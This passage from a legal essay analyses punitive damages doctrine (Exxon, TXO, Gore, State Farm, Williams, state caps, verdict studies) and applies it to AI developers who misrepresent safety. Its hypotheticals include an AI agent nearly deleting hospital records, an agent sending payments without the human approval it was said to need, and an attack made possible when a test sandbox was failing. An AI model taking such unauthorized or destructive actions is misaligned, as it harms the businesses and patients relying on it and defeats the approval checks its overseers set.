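The decision also leaves open what Exxon would have owed for something worse than recklessness, because the trial judge never asked the jury about any greater fault. Although the decision sets a rule of maritime law rather than interpreting the Constitution, Kerr (2010), in *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker*, noted that lower courts had already begun to rely on it in other kinds of cases. Souter encouraged this somewhat by writing in a footnote that the constitutional limit in Exxon's case "may well be 1:1". Justice Stevens would have upheld the $2.5 billion award because he thought that any fixed ratio should come from Congress and that jurors could reasonably condemn a company for letting a lapsed alcoholic command a supertanker.

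Some state legislatures have graded conduct more explicitly. According to Souter's survey of the laws then in force, Oklahoma capped punitive damages for reckless disregard at the greater of $100,000 or the compensation. For intentional and malicious conduct, it capped them at the greatest of $500,000, twice the compensation, or the defendant's financial benefit, but set no cap if the conduct also threatened life.

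Florida usually capped punitive damages at three times the compensation. It raised the cap to four times the compensation or $2 million, whichever was greater, if the defendant's only motive was unreasonable financial gain and a managing agent or other policymaker actually knew that the conduct was dangerous and likely to injure someone. The higher cap did not require a lie, so a memo showing that an executive released a dangerous model purely for money could be worth more to a Florida plaintiff than proof that she lied about it.

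### TXO's false claim and the harm it could have done

The decision most favorable to victims of deceit is the U.S. Supreme Court's *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993). TXO, an oil and gas company, had agreed to pay Alliance 22 percent of the revenue from a tract of land in West Virginia. It then tried to win back some of that money, although it knew that Alliance's title was good. It paid a coal company $6,000 for a worthless deed to the same oil and gas, tried to get a former owner of the coal rights to sign a false affidavit, and asked a court to resolve the supposed doubt about who owned the oil and gas.

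In *TXO*, Alliance's actual loss was $19,000 in legal fees. The jury added $10 million in punitive damages, a ratio of 526:1, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the award. Stevens, writing for three justices, compared it with what Alliance would have lost if the scheme had worked. Alliance put its share of the revenue at between $5 million and $8.3 million. Stevens accepted that these figures might be too high, but thought the award would be tolerable even if the potential loss was only $1 million. In *Gore*, the Court later said that the ratio in *TXO* was no more than 10:1 when measured against the potential loss.

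Kennedy cast a fourth vote to uphold the award. In his separate opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, he doubted that potential harm could justify it and relied instead on the malice of TXO's senior officers. Scalia and Thomas upheld it because they thought the Constitution did not limit the amount. Only three justices in *TXO* relied on potential harm, although majorities in *Gore* and *State Farm* later included it in the test.

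Potential harm is easier to measure when the defendant schemed to get a particular result. TXO wanted a larger share of a known stream of revenue. If an AI agent nearly deletes a hospital's records, nobody planned the deletion, even if the developer lied about the agent's safeguards, and the parties could argue at length about how much would have been lost. A judge could therefore reasonably give potential loss less weight than Stevens did in TXO.

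### When the injured person never believed the lie

Under the deceit factor, courts consider whether the harm was "the result of" deceit. A parent who let her son use a chatbot because she had read that it was safe for teenagers can show this fairly easily. It is much harder for bystanders and hacked companies to show, because they usually never heard the assurance.

*TXO* shows that the plaintiff doesn't have to be the person who was fooled. Alliance never doubted its title, but it had to pay lawyers because TXO disputed that title in bad faith. A lie can also injure one person by deceiving another. The passengers on Boeing's 737 MAX had not heard what Boeing's pilots told the FAA, but a judge found that the truth would have led to better-prepared crews.

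The same reasoning could help a bystander injured by an AI system. Suppose a developer tells a school district that its chatbot refuses to help plan violence, knowing this is false, and the district would otherwise have rejected the product. A student uses the chatbot to plan an attack and injures a classmate. The classmate never heard the assurance, but without it the student would not have had that chatbot at school. The classmate would still have to prove that the chatbot contributed to the attack and that the student would not have used another chatbot instead.

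A broader argument, that years of false reassurance contributed to every later injury, is weak proof in one plaintiff's case. It assumes that legislators would have acted sooner and customers would have demanded better safeguards if they had known the truth. That may well be true historically, particularly for tobacco, but the plaintiff would have to show which law would have passed, when, and how it would have protected her. The argument could also lead jurors to punish the company for harm to people other than the plaintiff, which the U.S. Supreme Court forbade in *Williams*.

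Lawyers could argue instead that the lie and the dangerous release were a single course of conduct. Kennedy excluded "dissimilar acts" that were independent of the ones that made State Farm liable, and a lie about the danger that injured the plaintiff is hardly dissimilar. But under *State Farm* the lie must also have harmed the plaintiff, and it did not if the same bystander would have suffered the same injury had the developer said nothing.

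The better rule is to count a lie as deceit only if somebody's reliance on it contributed to the injury. Otherwise, the lie can still be evidence that executives knew of the danger, which supports a finding of conscious disregard. A developer that lied may benefit from this rule if the person it injured happened not to rely on the lie, but the benefit is limited because the people it did deceive can sue over the lie, as can the state. Injured bystanders can also still recover substantial punitive damages. More than 32,000 fishermen, landowners and Native Alaskans shared the punitive award against Exxon, and their case did not depend on having believed anything the company said.

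Hugging Face would have to find someone whose reliance on a lie allowed the attack to happen. For example, an OpenAI engineer who knew the sandbox was failing might have told a manager that it was holding. If the manager had the power to stop the tests and would otherwise have done so, the lie helped cause the attack, even though nobody outside OpenAI heard it. Hugging Face would still have to show that somebody senior enough was to blame.

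### An illustration with numbers

The facts below are invented, and the ranges are rough estimates based on decided cases. In the first three versions, a chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice about a drug, and a jury awards $20 million in compensation for permanent injuries. The officer who approved the chatbot's release either lied to patients about the testing, knew of the danger but said nothing false, or honestly believed a mistaken report.

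In the near miss, an officer falsely assures a business that an AI agent cannot send payments without human approval. The agent sends $200,000 to the wrong account and tries to send another $10 million, but a bank clerk stops the second payment.

| Version | Compensation | Likely punitive damages | Ratio | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceit that the patient relied on | $20 million | $20–80 million | 1:1 to 4:1 | Physical injury and a deliberate lie support a high ratio, but the compensation is already large |
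| Conscious disregard only | $20 million | $10–40 million | 0.5:1 to 2:1 | *Exxon* points to 1:1 or less, but releasing a product for profit is worse than what Exxon did |
| Honest error | $20 million | None | None | Carelessness does not justify punishment |
| Near miss, with deceit | $200,000 | $800,000–1.8 million, or several million if the potential loss counts fully | 4:1 to 9:1, or much higher | The actual loss is small and the lie was deliberate |

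On these estimates, proof of the lie might double the injured patient's punitive damages, or it might add nothing. A judge who thinks 1:1 is the limit whenever compensation is substantial could award $20 million in both of the first two versions. The ranges also overlap because conscious disregard alone could bring an award of $80 million. The Pilliods, who sued over Roundup, kept punitive damages of four times their $17 million in compensation without suing for fraud.

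State law could also reduce the award. Florida's usual cap of three times the compensation would limit the patient to $60 million.

In the near miss, a punitive award of $10 million would be 50 times the actual loss but slightly less than the $10.2 million the business could have lost in total. The business would have to show a real likelihood of losing the second payment, and there probably was none if the bank blocked every unusual transfer of that size. Under *Williams*, the potential loss must also be the plaintiff's own, so jurors could not add other customers' possible losses to the $10.2 million.

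Proof of deceit matters most in this last version, because the loss is purely financial and the business might win no punitive damages without it.

### Should low statutory penalties limit the award?

Under the third guidepost, courts compare the punitive award with civil penalties for similar misconduct. In *Gore* the justices said that courts should give "substantial deference" to legislatures' views of the right punishment. Alabama's maximum civil penalty for a deceptive trade practice was $2,000, and the maximum in other states ranged from $5,000 to $10,000. BMW could not have learned from those laws that a first violation might cost it millions. In *State Farm*, the closest civil penalty was a $10,000 fine for an act of fraud, and the punitive award was $145 million.

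An AI developer could make the same comparison using California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation. A punitive award of $20 million would be 8,000 times that. The plaintiff would reply that the developer made its false claim to a million people, so the possible penalties come to $2.5 billion. Both calculations are somewhat artificial, because counting one violation ignores how widely the developer repeated the claim, while counting a million relies on harm to strangers, which a jury may not punish under *Williams*. In *State Farm*, the Court compared the award with the fine for a single act of fraud, which favors the developer.

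Low penalties have not kept punitive awards similarly low. After the U.S. Supreme Court sent *Gore* back, the Alabama Supreme Court set the award at $50,000, 25 times the state's maximum penalty. The Utah Supreme Court's final award against State Farm was about 900 times the $10,000 fine.

That is sensible, because legislatures often set these penalties for conduct that is less serious but easier to prove. A $2,500 penalty for a misleading advertisement, which requires no intent or injury, does not reflect what the legislature thinks a company should pay for knowingly telling a patient that a lethal dose is safe. California's SB 53 is a closer comparison because it covers false statements about catastrophic risk. But if its $1 million maximum were used as a cap, a developer whose lie helped kill 60 people could owe less in punitive damages than it might owe one family in compensation.

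Low penalties deserve more weight if the loss was small and financial, and the company had no earlier warning. In *Gore* the justices also asked whether a smaller sanction would have changed BMW's behavior. A developer that corrected a misleading page as soon as a regulator complained could fairly raise the same question about its own case.

Souter made better use of penalties in *Exxon* by looking at how much they rise with knowledge, rather than comparing dollar amounts. Congress had set fines of up to $25,000 a day for negligent water pollution and up to $50,000 a day for knowing pollution. Knowledge doubled the maximum fine, just as a 1:1 ratio of punitive to compensatory damages doubles what a defendant pays. The new AI laws offer less guidance of this kind. New York's RAISE Act sets higher penalties for repeated violations, but neither it nor SB 53 sets a higher maximum for a deliberate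 lie than for an unreasonable mistake.

Kennedy accepted that criminal penalties show how seriously a state takes the conduct, but he thought they were less useful for setting a dollar amount.

### What studies of verdicts found

Punitive damages are rare even among plaintiffs who win at trial. Eisenberg, Heise and colleagues (2010) report in *Decision to Award Punitive Damages* that earlier studies found them in about 3 to 5 percent of those wins. One reason is that plaintiffs seldom seek them. Eisenberg and colleagues found that plaintiffs had done so in only about 10 percent of tried cases, using records of state trials from 2005.

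Evidence on whether deceit raises the amount is mostly indirect. RAND's *Punitive Damage Awards in Financial Injury Jury Verdicts* examined disputes over money, in which plaintiffs often allege fraud or bad faith. The median punitive award was 1.4 times the compensation overall, almost four times in insurance cases and just under three times in the "other commercial" category. For comparison, the medians of 0.62:1 and 0.66:1 that Souter cited came from *Juries, Judges, and Punitive Damages*, by Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, which studied thousands of trials of many kinds from 1992, 1996 and 2001.

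The difference fits the idea that jurors punish dishonesty more heavily than carelessness, but doesn't prove it. Financial cases usually involve no bodily injury, and the same punitive award can produce a higher ratio when the loss is smaller. The two studies also covered different courts and years. Insurance cases may stand out because the defendants are rich or because jurors dislike insurers, whether or not anyone lied. A better test would compare cases with similar injuries where the jury did and did not find fraud. The closest example is a single Oregon jury that punished Philip Morris for fraud but not for negligence.

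Researchers have also disputed how Souter used their figures. He worried that awards were unpredictable, because the average ratio for juries was 2.90:1, far above the median, and a few awards were enormous multiples of the compensation. Eisenberg, Heise and Wells, whose earlier article had supplied those numbers, replied in *Variability in Punitive Damages* (2010) that the high and variable ratio was an artifact of the analysis. They concluded that their findings did not support applying the 1:1 limit widely. A plaintiff who has proved deceit could cite this paper against a developer that treats *Exxon* as a general rule, and could also point out that the *Exxon* jury was never asked about anything worse than recklessness.
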